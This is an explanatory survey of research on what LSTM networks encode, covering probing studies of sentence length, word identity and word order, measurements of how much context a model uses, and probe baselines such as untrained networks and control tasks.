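# What LSTM language models encode: sentence length, words, word order, subject-verb agreement and brackets

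## Recurrent language models and ways to look inside them

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that reads text one word or character at a time and carries a memory forward from step to step. In the mid-2010s it was the usual choice for text, and engineers used it to build systems for translation, speech recognition and image captioning. The memory is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers, and no designer assigns them meanings. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers studied trained LSTMs to find out what the numbers represent, such as the length of a sentence, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether a quotation mark is still open.

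### Predicting the next word or character

Many of the networks they examined were language models. A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next word or, in some studies, each possible next character. After "the children went outside to", a good model gives "play" a high probability and "refrigerator" a probability of almost zero. Training needs only a large body of text, since the next word in the text serves as the right answer. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

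The simplest language models, n-gram models, contain no neural network. They use only the last n−1 words to predict the next one, and estimate its probability by counting how often word sequences occur in a text. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give an example based on 9,332 user queries to a restaurant guide. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so a bigram model, which uses only the previous word, gives "want" a probability of about 0.33 after "I". For the sentence "I want English food", the model makes five predictions (four words and the end of the sentence), with probabilities 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, about 0.000031.

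Since that product shrinks with every extra word, researchers compare models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Lower perplexity is better. Here the average loss over the five predictions is about 2.08, so the perplexity is about 8, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words on average. Because perplexity is an average and most words in a text are of common kinds in common constructions, a model can score well and still fail on the rare sentences that would show whether it has learned a grammatical rule.

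N-gram models often fail when a word depends on another word outside their short window. In "the length of the forewings is", the verb is singular because "length" is singular. A model that predicts from the previous two words has only "the forewings", so it will tend to favour "are". Widening the window has limited benefit, because longer strings are rarer and most never occur in the text used to count them.

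### Elman's recurrent networks

A recurrent network does away with the fixed window. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state, and at each step it computes a new one from the current word and the previous hidden state. In its simplest modern form the rule is

h_t = tanh(U·h_(t−1) + W·x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the current word, U and W are tables of weights, and tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Whatever the network takes from earlier text has to pass through h_(t−1), a single vector of fixed size.

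In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained networks of this type to predict the next item in a sequence and examined their hidden states. For one experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. The network received each word as an arbitrary code unrelated to its meaning or part of speech. After training, Elman averaged each word's 150 hidden values across all its contexts and grouped the words by similarity. Verbs formed one large group and nouns another. Within the nouns, animate things were separated from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. These categories helped with prediction because words of the same class tend to have the same neighbours.

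Elman acknowledged in a footnote that averaging could by itself make words of the same class look alike. As Tony Plate had pointed out to him, hidden values depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class follow similar words. Researchers have therefore been aware since the start of this work that a method of analysis might create the pattern it finds.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a network with 70 hidden units on a new artificial language. The language had 23 items, its sentences could contain nested relative clauses, and its verbs had to agree with their subjects. The network failed to learn when Elman included complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple ones and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75 per cent. Given "boys who Mary chases", it then predicted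 a verb that agreed with "boys", even though "Mary" was closer.

Elman analyzed the network's hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the second of these directions, the states for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart through the relative clause and came together after the main verb. The network kept track of the main subject's number (singular or plural) until the main verb arrived, then dropped it. This record became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. It was also spread over many units, and Elman thought an interesting direction might not line up with any single unit.

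Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an early version of Elman's network on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found, again by grouping hidden states, that the states encoded the path the string had taken through the grammar.

### The LSTM, one step at a time

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over long distances. Suppose a word affects a prediction fifty steps later. To learn from an error in that prediction, the training procedure has to send a correction back through all fifty updates, and each update multiplies the correction by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about half a per cent of the correction reaches the word. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, avoided this problem by giving each unit a protected memory value, through which the correction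 could flow back without fading, and gates to control access to that value. On artificial tasks, their networks learned dependencies spanning more than 1,000 steps.

The original LSTM unit had no way to clear its memory. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) observed that if the input was a continuous stream with no marked endings at which to reset the network, the stored values could grow without limit until the network broke down. They added a forget gate, which the LSTMs of the 2010s generally have.

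A gate is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, every unit computes three of them and a candidate value for its memory, all from the current input x_t and the previous hidden state h_(t−1). In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) give in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, with the constant terms left out, the step runs as follows:

- forget gate: f = σ(W_f·[x_t, h_(t−1)])
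- input gate: i = σ(W_i·[x_t, h_(t−1)])
- output gate: o = σ(W_o·[x_t, h_(t−1)])
- candidate value: g = tanh(W_g·[x_t, h_(t−1)])
- cell state: c_t = f·c_(t−1) + i·g
- hidden state: h_t = o·tanh(c_t)

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each W is a set of weights that training adjusts. The cell state c_t is the LSTM's internal memory, and the hidden state h_t is the vector the LSTM passes to the next layer and the next step. A unit, which older papers often call a "cell", is one coordinate of the layer, with its own gates and memory value.

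An example with numbers may help. Take a single unit whose memory value is 1.5, and imagine that in this network a high value means "the subject is plural". The next word produces an input gate of 0.1, a candidate value of −0.8 and an output gate of 0.9. If the forget gate is 0.98, the new memory value is

c_t = 0.98 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 1.47 − 0.08 = 1.39

and the unit passes on h_t = 0.9 × tanh(1.39), or about 0.79. The plural subject is still on record. Now leave everything else alone and set the forget gate to 0.02:

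c_t = 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05

The unit passes on about −0.04, and the old value has all but gone in one step.

Small differences in how close the forget gate is to 1 have a large effect over many steps. If no new input arrives, a forget gate that stays at 0.98 preserves 82 per cent of the value after ten steps but only 13 per cent after a hundred. A gate that stays at 0.999 preserves about 90 per cent after a hundred steps. When the output gate is near 0, the unit can hold a large value in its cell state while its hidden state is close to 0, so a researcher who examines only hidden states may miss it.

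In a language model, a final set of weights uses the top layer's hidden state to produce one score for each possible next word. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The network's equations determine how a unit can keep a value, but what it keeps depends on training.

### From small grammars to real text, and three kinds of network

Elman had written the grammar that generated every sentence his networks read. The LSTMs of the mid-2010s learned from novels, encyclopedia articles and computer code, where no one has a full list of the rules, so it was harder to tell what they had learned. They worked well enough to be used in products, but Karpathy and colleagues remarked in 2015 that the reasons for this success were still poorly understood, and reported single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Linguists had a further reason to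 study these networks. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) explains that they start without parse trees or grammatical categories, so any grammar they acquire bears on the long dispute over whether learning a language requires innate structure.

The studies that followed examined three kinds of network, all of which fit the equations above. Some looked at auto-encoders, which compress a sentence into one vector and then rebuild the sentence from that vector. In 2017, Adi and colleagues tested sentence vectors from auto-encoders for length, word identity and word order. Other studies trained an LSTM directly on a grammar task, with the right answers supplied. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues gave a network the beginnings of sentences and trained it to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The rest studied language models, which are trained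 only to predict the next word.

A finding about one kind of network may not hold for another, because each training task rewards storing different information. An auto-encoder has to keep every word and its position to rebuild the sentence. A language model can discard a word once it no longer helps prediction, and it may well do so to make room. A network trained on a grammar task receives a correction for every wrong verb. Its success shows that an LSTM can learn to track the subject with those corrections, but not that it will learn to do so from plain text.

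Elman had already encountered a version of this contrast in 1990. In one of his tests, each third digit in a stream of zeros and ones depended on the two before it. A network could reproduce its current input perfectly without learning anything about order, but it could not predict the next digit well that way. Rebuilding a whole sentence from one vector is harder than copying the current input, and does require information about order. Zhang and Bowman made a direct comparison on real text. They trained recurrent networks on language modelling, translation, auto-encoding and predicting neighbouring sentences, then tried to predict grammatical categories from the hidden layers. According to Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), who review the work in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, the language models did best overall.

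### Four ways to look inside

The most common method is to train a probe, a separate classifier that uses a network's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the subject is plural. A probe can show whether the vectors contain this information, but on its own it can't show whether the network uses it. Probes are also called diagnostic classifiers, auxiliary tasks or decoders.

Behavioural tests check whether a model's predictions follow a grammatical rule, without examining the internal vectors that produce them. The researcher chooses sentences on which the rule and a simpler shortcut give different answers, then compares the probabilities that the model assigns. For example, a model that follows the rule for subject-verb agreement should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "the length of the forewings".

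A researcher can also plot one unit's activity along a text, for example by colouring each character according to the unit's value as the network reads it. This shows when the unit switches on and off, and can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But people can easily see patterns that aren't there, and a unit that appears to follow quotation marks in one passage may do something else in the next.

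None of these methods establishes cause. To test whether the network depends on the stored information, researchers ablate a unit, which means setting its activation to zero, or edit the hidden state in a chosen direction, and then see what changes in the output. Giulianelli and colleagues combined this with probing in 2018. They trained probes to read the subject's number from a language model's internal states, and where a probe got it wrong, they shifted the hidden state towards the right answer. Alishahi and colleagues report that this improved the model's own predictions, which is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy alone.

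Transformers have since replaced LSTMs, and the large language models that Jurafsky and Martin describe in 2025 are transformers. They use attention instead of a step-by-step memory, which gives the network access to a large window of earlier states at once. Linzen and Baroni note that this access makes recurrence largely redundant. Researchers have applied probing methods to transformers too. As early as 2018, Raganato and Tiedemann were training probes on the internal vectors of a transformer built for translation.

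## Sentence length, word identity and word order

A sentence's length, words and word order are easy to see on the page, but it is much less obvious which of them an LSTM still encodes after compressing the sentence into a few hundred numbers. In the mid-2010s, engineers often used sentence vectors as ready-made input for other tasks, such as deciding whether a review was favourable, and judged the vectors by how well those tasks went. This showed which vectors were more useful, but very little about what they contained. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) instead trained a separate probe for each of the three properties.

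### Three probes on an auto-encoder's vectors

Adi and colleagues studied an LSTM auto-encoder, in which one LSTM (the encoder) turns a sentence into a vector and another (the decoder) rebuilds the sentence from that vector. They trained the pair on a million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words, then examined only the encoder's vectors.

For comparison, they used one of the simplest sentence vectors, the average of the sentence's word vectors. The word vectors came from word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. An average is the same whatever order the words are in, so it can't record their order. They made both kinds of sentence vector in five sizes: 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 numbers.

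Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer, as wide as its input. It trained on the vectors of 150,000 sentences, and the researchers tested it on 25,000 others. The tasks were as follows:

- Length: the probe receives the sentence vector and picks one of eight ranges, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. This is a choice among classes, so it needs no negative examples. Always picking the most common range gives 20.1 per cent.
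- Word identity: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and answers whether the word occurs in the sentence. The positive example is a random word from the sentence. The negative example is a word that does not occur in it but serves as the positive example for some other sentence. Guessing gives 50 per cent.
- Word order: the probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and answers whether the first comes before the second. The negative example is the same pair the other way round. Guessing again gives 50 per cent.

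The rule for negative examples in the word-identity task is meant to stop the probe from memorizing particular words as "yes" or "no" words, which would let it score well without using the sentence vector. The probe tended to do this when the researchers drew absent words at random from the whole corpus.

The LSTM's vectors gave accuracies of 82 to 87 per cent on sentence length once they were large enough, with little change from 300 numbers upwards. The averages gave 45 to 65 per cent. The largest LSTM reached 91 per cent on word order, and the averages reached 70 per cent. Most of the LSTM's improvement on word order came by the time its vectors had 500 numbers.

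Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 numbers beat the LSTM by a wide margin on word identity. The LSTM's accuracy rose as its vectors grew to 750 numbers, then fell at 1,000, even though the auto-encoder with 1,000 numbers was no worse at rebuilding sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that a larger decoder is a better language model, so it can guess more words from the ones it has just produced, and the encoder can leave more out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Accuracy on word identity also fell roughly in a straight line for all the vectors as sentences got longer.

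These scores are probably higher than they would be on new sentences, because the 200,000 sentences that supplied the probing data were among the million used to train the encoders. The researchers deliberately did this to test each encoder on what were presumably its best vectors. The scores are therefore better evidence of what an LSTM vector can hold than of how well an encoder handles unseen sentences.

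### Why an average reveals length

The averages' score on length surprised Adi and colleagues, because dividing by the number of words should remove any trace of that number. To test whether some words are typical of long sentences and so indicate the length, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary and ran the length test again. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so the choice of words could explain very little of the score.

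A better explanation is the norm of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Word vectors point in many different directions and partly cancel when one averages them, and the more of them there are, the more they cancel. Suppose that a sentence has n words with independent vectors v_1 to v_n, and that each of the d coordinates has mean zero and variance σ². The sentence vector is

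a = (v_1 + … + v_n)/n

Each coordinate of the sum has variance nσ². Dividing by n divides the variance by n², so each coordinate of a has variance σ²/n. Because the mean is zero, this variance is also the expected square of the coordinate, and adding up all d of them gives

E‖a‖² = dσ²/n

With d = 300 and σ² = 1, the expected squared norm is 60 for a 5-word sentence and 15 for a 20-word sentence, so the norm falls from about 7.7 to about 3.9.

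The formula also predicts that long sentences will be harder to tell apart by length. Going from 5 words to 8 lowers the norm by 21 per cent, while going from 30 to 33 lowers it by less than 5 per cent. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, a sentence's norm will typically be about 4 per cent off its expected value at d = 300, which is enough to make the norms of longer sentences overlap across length ranges. Real word vectors also have a mean μ that is not exactly zero, so the expected squared norm becomes ‖μ‖² + dσ²/n, which levels off at ‖μ‖² instead of falling towards zero. Adi and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the norm against sentence length. The norm fell clearly among short sentences, and the fall faded among longer ones.

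So the averaged word vectors contain sentence length as a by-product of arithmetic, and nothing in their training rewarded it. By contrast, Karpathy and colleagues found a unit that tracked the length of a line, which helped their model predict line breaks. A probe can't distinguish between these two cases.

### Word pairs, shuffled sentences and skip-thought

The averages also reached 70 per cent on word order, even though an average contains no order. A probe can often guess the order from the words alone, because "the" is more likely to come before "river" than after it, whatever the sentence. To test this, Adi and colleagues gave the probe only the two words, without the sentence vector. For the averages, this lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of their apparent information about order therefore came from the word pair itself, and the small remainder may reflect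 the way certain words in a sentence make certain orders more likely.

The LSTM's score fell much further without the sentence vector, so its vectors do record word order. But a probe that has never seen the sentence gets about two thirds of the answers right. This is a fairer baseline than 50 per cent, and it makes the score of 91 per cent less impressive.

Another control tested whether the encoder depended on normal English word order. The researchers randomly shuffled the words of each sentence, encoded the result with the same encoders, and repeated the three tasks. The averages scored the same as before on length and identity, since averaging ignores word order, but fell to chance on the order task. The LSTM's results were close to the originals on all three tasks, with a small drop on order. Some of this drop must come from losing the hints that word pairs give about their order in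 normal sentences. The encoder seems to store whatever sequence it receives, grammatical or not. The result also slightly eases the worry about the training data, because the encoder was not trained on the shuffled versions of these sentences.

The decoder did much worse when the words in each sentence were shuffled. The largest auto-encoder's BLEU on its own input, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a text matches a reference, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. The probe's accuracy shows that the vector still contained the word order, but the decoder could no longer turn it into the right sentence. Adi and colleagues concluded that most of what the auto-encoder had learned about English was in the decoder, which engineers discard when they want sentence vectors.

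Not all recurrent encoders are this insensitive to word order. Skip-thought, which encodes a sentence and then predicts the sentences before and after it, uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM with one state vector instead of two. Probes on the ready-made model's vectors of 4,800 numbers scored 82.1 per cent on length, 79.7 on word identity and 81.1 on order. On shuffled sentences, these scores fell to 68.2, 76.4 and 76.5. The length score fell by about 14 points even though shuffling a sentence doesn't change how many words it has. Skip-thought was trained on a different corpus and its vectors were far larger, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the auto-encoder's. But the drop between its own scores is good evidence that its encoding relies on sentences looking like normal English.

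### The same questions with stricter tests

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, revised these tests and added others, for ten in all. They objected that two of the earlier tasks gave the probe word vectors alongside the sentence vector, which made it hard to tell which vectors the answer came from. In their version, the probe receives only the sentence vector. For word identity, they chose 1,000 mid-frequency words and collected sentences that each contain exactly one of them, and the probe has to identify which one. For word order, they swapped two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, and the probe has to identify the altered sentences.

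They also kept the probing sentences separate from the encoders' training data. They took the probing sentences from books and trained the auto-encoder and the translation models on the proceedings of the European Parliament. Most of their encoders were bidirectional LSTMs, in which one LSTM reads the sentence forwards and another backwards. The table gives percentage accuracies for the version that uses the final hidden states as the sentence vector.

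| What the encoder trained to do | Length, six ranges | Which of 1,000 words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the sentence | 99.3 | 23.3 | 62.0 |
| Translate it into French | 83.5 | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| Predict the next sentence | 68.1 | 35.9 | 60.1 |
| Produce its parse tree | 94.0 | 14.0 | 78.6 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 75.9 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| No encoder: averaged word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 50.8 |

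Averages again did well on length, at 66.6 per cent, with other word vectors and another corpus. A linear classifier still got 54.8 per cent, although it can only compute weighted sums of the coordinates and therefore can't compute the norm. The averages must therefore contain information about length besides their norm. Some of it may come from punctuation, since most sentences contain one full stop, whose vector has a weight of 1/n in the average of a sentence with n tokens.

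The auto-encoder's scores are harder to explain. The probe predicted sentence length from its vectors almost perfectly but identified the right word less than a quarter of the time, even though the network was trained only to reproduce words. The change of subject from parliamentary debates to books may have contributed, but it can't be the main reason, because the translation encoders were trained on the same debates and scored more than twice as high. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector contains the words, but in a form too complicated for their probe to extract easily. They used a linear classifier for this task because it consistently did better than a network with a hidden layer.

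Encoders appear to retain sentence length only if their training requires it. As the translation models trained, accuracy on length fell while accuracy on word identity kept rising. Across more than 40 encoders, those that scored higher on length tended to do worse on most practical tasks, such as classifying reviews, while those that scored higher on word identity tended to do better on all of them.

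The remaining probes covered grammar and meaning, including the depth of the parse tree, the tense of the main verb, and the number of its subject and object. Translation encoders did well on most of these. But averaging the word vectors gave 82.1 per cent on subject number, even though an average can't mark which noun is the subject. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In 75.9 per cent of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the majority number in the sentence, so a probe could do well by predicting the majority number. Some encoders with random, untrained weights also scored highly, which makes it harder to tell what the others had learned from training.

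### Finding the item at each position

The auto-encoder's 23.3 per cent raises the general question of whether a network can depend on information that a probe fails to find. This is hard to answer with real sentences, because nobody can list everything that a sentence vector ought to contain. Later researchers used random sequences, for which a complete list is possible.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to read six tokens drawn at random from a set of 20 and output them in either the same or the reverse order. These are encoder-decoder networks, not language models. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state, so that state has to carry all six tokens and their positions. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on sequences it had not trained on. Zhang and McCoy then used six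 linear probes, one for each position, to predict the tokens from the final state. Random guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

For the simple recurrent networks the probes were almost perfect, at 99.78 per cent or better in every position. The LSTMs gave these accuracies:

| LSTM's task | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
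| Reverse | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

In the reversal task, the probe for the first token was wrong about a third of the time, although the decoder always produced that token correctly. Probes on the GRUs also did poorly, with accuracy as low as 58.7 per cent. In both tasks, the probes were most accurate on the token the decoder had to produce first, the first token in copying and the sixth in reversal. The decoder can extract the other tokens over several steps, while a linear probe has to extract each one in a single calculation.

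Zhang and McCoy propose a formula for these states that gives each token a vector f and each position a vector r. To store token 7 in third place, the formula multiplies every coordinate of f_7 by every coordinate of r_3, which gives a grid of products. It then adds up the grids for all positions and uses a linear map to compress the total to the size of the network's state. They fitted this formula to the LSTMs' states and gave its output to the original decoders in place of the real states. The decoders produced the whole sequence correctly at least 99.98 per cent of the time, so the formula captures nearly everything that the decoders use.

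The formula also let them calculate a linear probe directly, without training one. These calculated probes tended to do badly where the trained ones did, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from how the network stores the tokens. Some of it seems to come from training the probe. For the LSTM's first token in the reversal task, the calculated probe scored 75.6 per cent and the trained probe 65.9 per cent, so training had apparently missed a better linear probe.

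Linear probes can fail altogether on a small enough network. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs of various sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. In the smallest ones, with 48 or 64 units, the gates that admit new input closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Similarly, the number 4.72 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 as 4 + 0.7 + 0.02. No linear function returns the second digit of every such number. To get the 7, one has to find the 4 and subtract it first.

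Csordás and colleagues confirmed this by editing the states. They subtracted one token's vector at the scale for its position, added another token's vector at the same scale, and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. Networks with 48 units did so 83 per cent of the time. Other edits assumed that each position had its own set of directions in the state, the structure a linear probe detects. These never worked in the 48-unit networks but always worked in GRUs with 1,024 units, which had room to store the tokens separately.

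They used GRUs because an LSTM has two states to edit, so their result doesn't automatically carry over to LSTMs. Neither study shows that the 2018 auto-encoder stored its words this way. But the two studies do establish that the mechanism Conneau and colleagues proposed to explain the 23.3 per cent occurs in gated networks.

### How far back a language model uses words and their order

A language model, unlike an auto-encoder, can drop words that no longer help it predict the next one. Adi and colleagues did not test a language model, but Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained a standard three-layer LSTM language model on newspaper articles (the Penn Treebank) and another on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2). Instead of using a probe, they altered the text before a word and used the model's loss to measure how much worse it predicted that word.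 They counted distance in tokens, which here are words and punctuation marks. The average sentence had 21 to 24 tokens.

They began by cutting off the text beyond a certain distance. With only the last 150 tokens of a newspaper text, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia text, perplexity was within 1 per cent of its value with the full preceding text. They estimated that the model typically uses about 200 tokens of context, and this number stayed the same when they varied the model's size. It did depend on the word being predicted: only the last ten tokens made a difference for determiners such as "the", compared with about 50 for frequent words in general and more than 200 for infrequent ones.

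Shuffling or reversing a stretch of 20 tokens increased the model's loss substantially when the stretch was within the most recent 20 tokens, roughly the current sentence, and far less when it was farther back. In a second test, every token between a chosen starting point and the 300th token back was scrambled. This had no effect on the loss when the starting point was more than 50 tokens back.

To check whether the model used text that far back at all, Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the distant words with a random passage from the training data. This raised the loss, whereas scrambling the words had not. Between about 50 and 200 tokens back, the model's predictions therefore depend on which words occurred but not on their order. The researchers describe what the model retains at this distance as a rough record of the topic.

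Two further experiments support that description. The first deleted only certain kinds of word. Removing all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs five or more tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent, while deleting the same number of tokens at random raised it by 17 per cent. Removing all the other words, such as "of" and "the", raised it no more than random deletion did. Among words 20 or more tokens back, only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs had much influence.

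The second experiment tested words that had already occurred in the text. If the earlier occurrence was within the last 50 tokens, deleting it raised perplexity by almost 9 per cent, while deleting everything more than 50 tokens back raised it by 3.5 per cent. If the word had occurred only further back, deleting it raised perplexity by 2 per cent, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12 per cent. So the model seems to copy recent words directly but predict distant ones from the general subject of the text. An add-on that stored past hidden states and let the model copy the words associated with them helped most with the distant words, as one would expect if the LSTM no longer represented those words individually.

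These distances measure only what the model uses to make predictions. A probe might still find the order of words 100 tokens back in the model's state, even if that information doesn't affect the predictions and so doesn't change the loss. The measurements may also overstate how much the model relies on context, because it was not trained on scrambled or cut-off text and part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Khandelwal and colleagues accept this and treat their measured losses as upper limits. They cite a 2017 study by Chelba and colleagues, in which an LSTM trained from the start with only 13 tokens of context had a perplexity about 8 per cent higher than with unlimited context. Cutting an ordinary model down to 13 tokens after training raised perplexity by 25 per cent.

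Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested memory without damaging the text. They wrote short stories in which a woman notes down a list of nouns, does something else, and then reads the list again. If a model has kept the list, its loss should be lower the second time. The LSTM's loss was lower only for the first few nouns, and only when the text between the lists was short. Changing the order of the nouns in the second list made no difference. The LSTM did better when the nouns were related, such as "robin", "sparrow" and "heron", which again suggests that it keeps a record of the topic more than of the words. Even the shortest text between the lists was 26 tokens long, so the first list was outside the range where Khandelwal and colleagues had found local order to matter much.

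Armeni and colleagues gave the same stories to transformers. One had 12 layers and was trained on the same Wikipedia corpus as the LSTM. Its loss on the second list of ten unrelated nouns was 88 per cent of its loss on the first when the order was the same and 92 per cent when the order changed, so it had kept some information about order, though the effect was small. For GPT-2, which also has 12 layers but was trained on a much larger corpus, the figures were 2 per cent and 58 per cent.

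## What a probe's accuracy shows

Much of the evidence on sentence length, words and word order came from probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a network's vectors. If a probe is accurate, researchers infer that the vectors encode the property. Adi and colleagues ran controls that exposed one weakness in this inference, since their probe could often guess the order of two words without the sentence vector. Later researchers objected more broadly that the network may never have learned the property, that the probe may be learning it instead, or that the network may store the property without using it.

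### Probing a network that has learned nothing

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs before any training, when their weights were still random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. They compared these with LSTMs trained on four tasks: language modelling, translation from English into German, auto-encoding and skip-thought. They took all their text from the same news collections, in sets of 1, 5, 15 and 63 million sentences. Earlier comparisons had often used different text for each task. The translation models needed paired sentences, so they were trained on only the two smaller sets.

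They built their bidirectional language model by training a forward and a backward model separately and joining the hidden states end to end.

Each probe was a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It received the hidden state at one word and predicted that word's grammatical tag. The researchers used two sets of tags. One has 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun and past-tense verb. The other has 1,327 "supertags" from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specify how a word combines with the words around it. The supertag of a transitive verb, for example, specifies an object to the verb's right and a subject to its left.

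The table gives percentage accuracies for the better of each network's two layers, after training on the largest set of text available for the task. The columns give results for probes trained on all of the probe's training data (about 40,000 sentences), a tenth of it, or a hundredth. The first row is a baseline that uses no network and gives each word the tag it most often had in the probe's training data.

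| Source of the states | Part of speech, all data | 10% | 1% | CCG, all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network: most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Auto-encoder (without attention) | 91.7 | 89.5 | 80.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.6 |
| Translation encoder (with attention) | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
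| Forward language model | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.3 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

When trained on all the available data, a probe on the untrained LSTM got 93.7 per cent of the parts of speech right. That is only about 3 points below the best result from a trained network, and better than the result from an auto-encoder trained on 63 million sentences. Without this comparison, 93.7 per cent would have looked like good evidence that a network had learned parts of speech.

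A random network can do this because of how an LSTM updates its memory. With weights this small, every gate stays close to σ(0) = 0.5, so each unit keeps about half of its memory at each step. The state is then a mixture of recent words, with a weight of about a half for the current word, a quarter for the word before it, and an eighth for the one before that. Different words leave different random patterns in the state, and a probe can learn to recognize them. It can then memorize which tag goes with which combination of words, for example that "love" is a verb after "I" and a noun after "the".

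Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify the word a fixed number of places away, from a set of about 1,000 words of moderate frequency. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than probes on any trained one. The trained networks had kept less information about which words were nearby, yet probes on the best of them tagged words more accurately, so that advantage in tagging can't come from memorized word combinations alone.

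This is much clearer when the probe has less training data. A probe trained on 400 sentences sees too few combinations for memorizing them to help much. Its accuracy on the untrained LSTM fell to 74.5 per cent, which is worse than using no network. On the bidirectional language model it fell by only 2 points, to 94.8. The gap between the trained and untrained networks grew from 3 points to 20. The main effect of training was to arrange the information so that a probe can learn the tags from a few examples.

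The untrained baseline also helps explain differences between layers. For most of the trained networks, probes predicted part-of-speech tags more accurately from the first layer than from the second. The untrained networks had the same pattern, so at least some of the difference must come from the way LSTM layers are stacked, rather than from the networks learning simple grammar first and building on it.

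Among the training tasks, language modelling produced the states from which probes predicted grammatical labels most accurately. Probes of a bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences scored 96.4 per cent on parts of speech and 92.5 per cent on supertags, better than probes of a translation encoder trained on 5 million or a skip-thought encoder trained on 63 million. This advantage did not extend to the language model that read only forwards, which scored slightly lower on supertags than the untrained LSTM when the probes were trained on all the available data. That comparison favours the untrained LSTM, which read the sentence in both directions, because a supertag often depends on later words. Zhang and Bowman also note that a language model is corrected at every word during training, and that this may suit it to probes that predict one label per word.

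### Random labels as a test of the probe

In their review, Alishahi and colleagues warned that the untrained LSTM's high score might reflect learning by the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model trained on 5.5 billion words. Many engineers then used its hidden states as input for other systems.

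They gave the probe a second task, the control task, in which the right answers are random. For parts of speech, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be a preposition and "the" an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

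Suppose two probes each give 95 of 100 test words the right part of speech. On the random tags, the first probe gets 60 right and the second gets 93, so their selectivities are 35 and 2 points. The second probe could have reached 95 largely by memorizing a tag for each word, so its score is weak evidence about the network. The first memorizes less well, so more of its success must depend on how the network has arranged its states.

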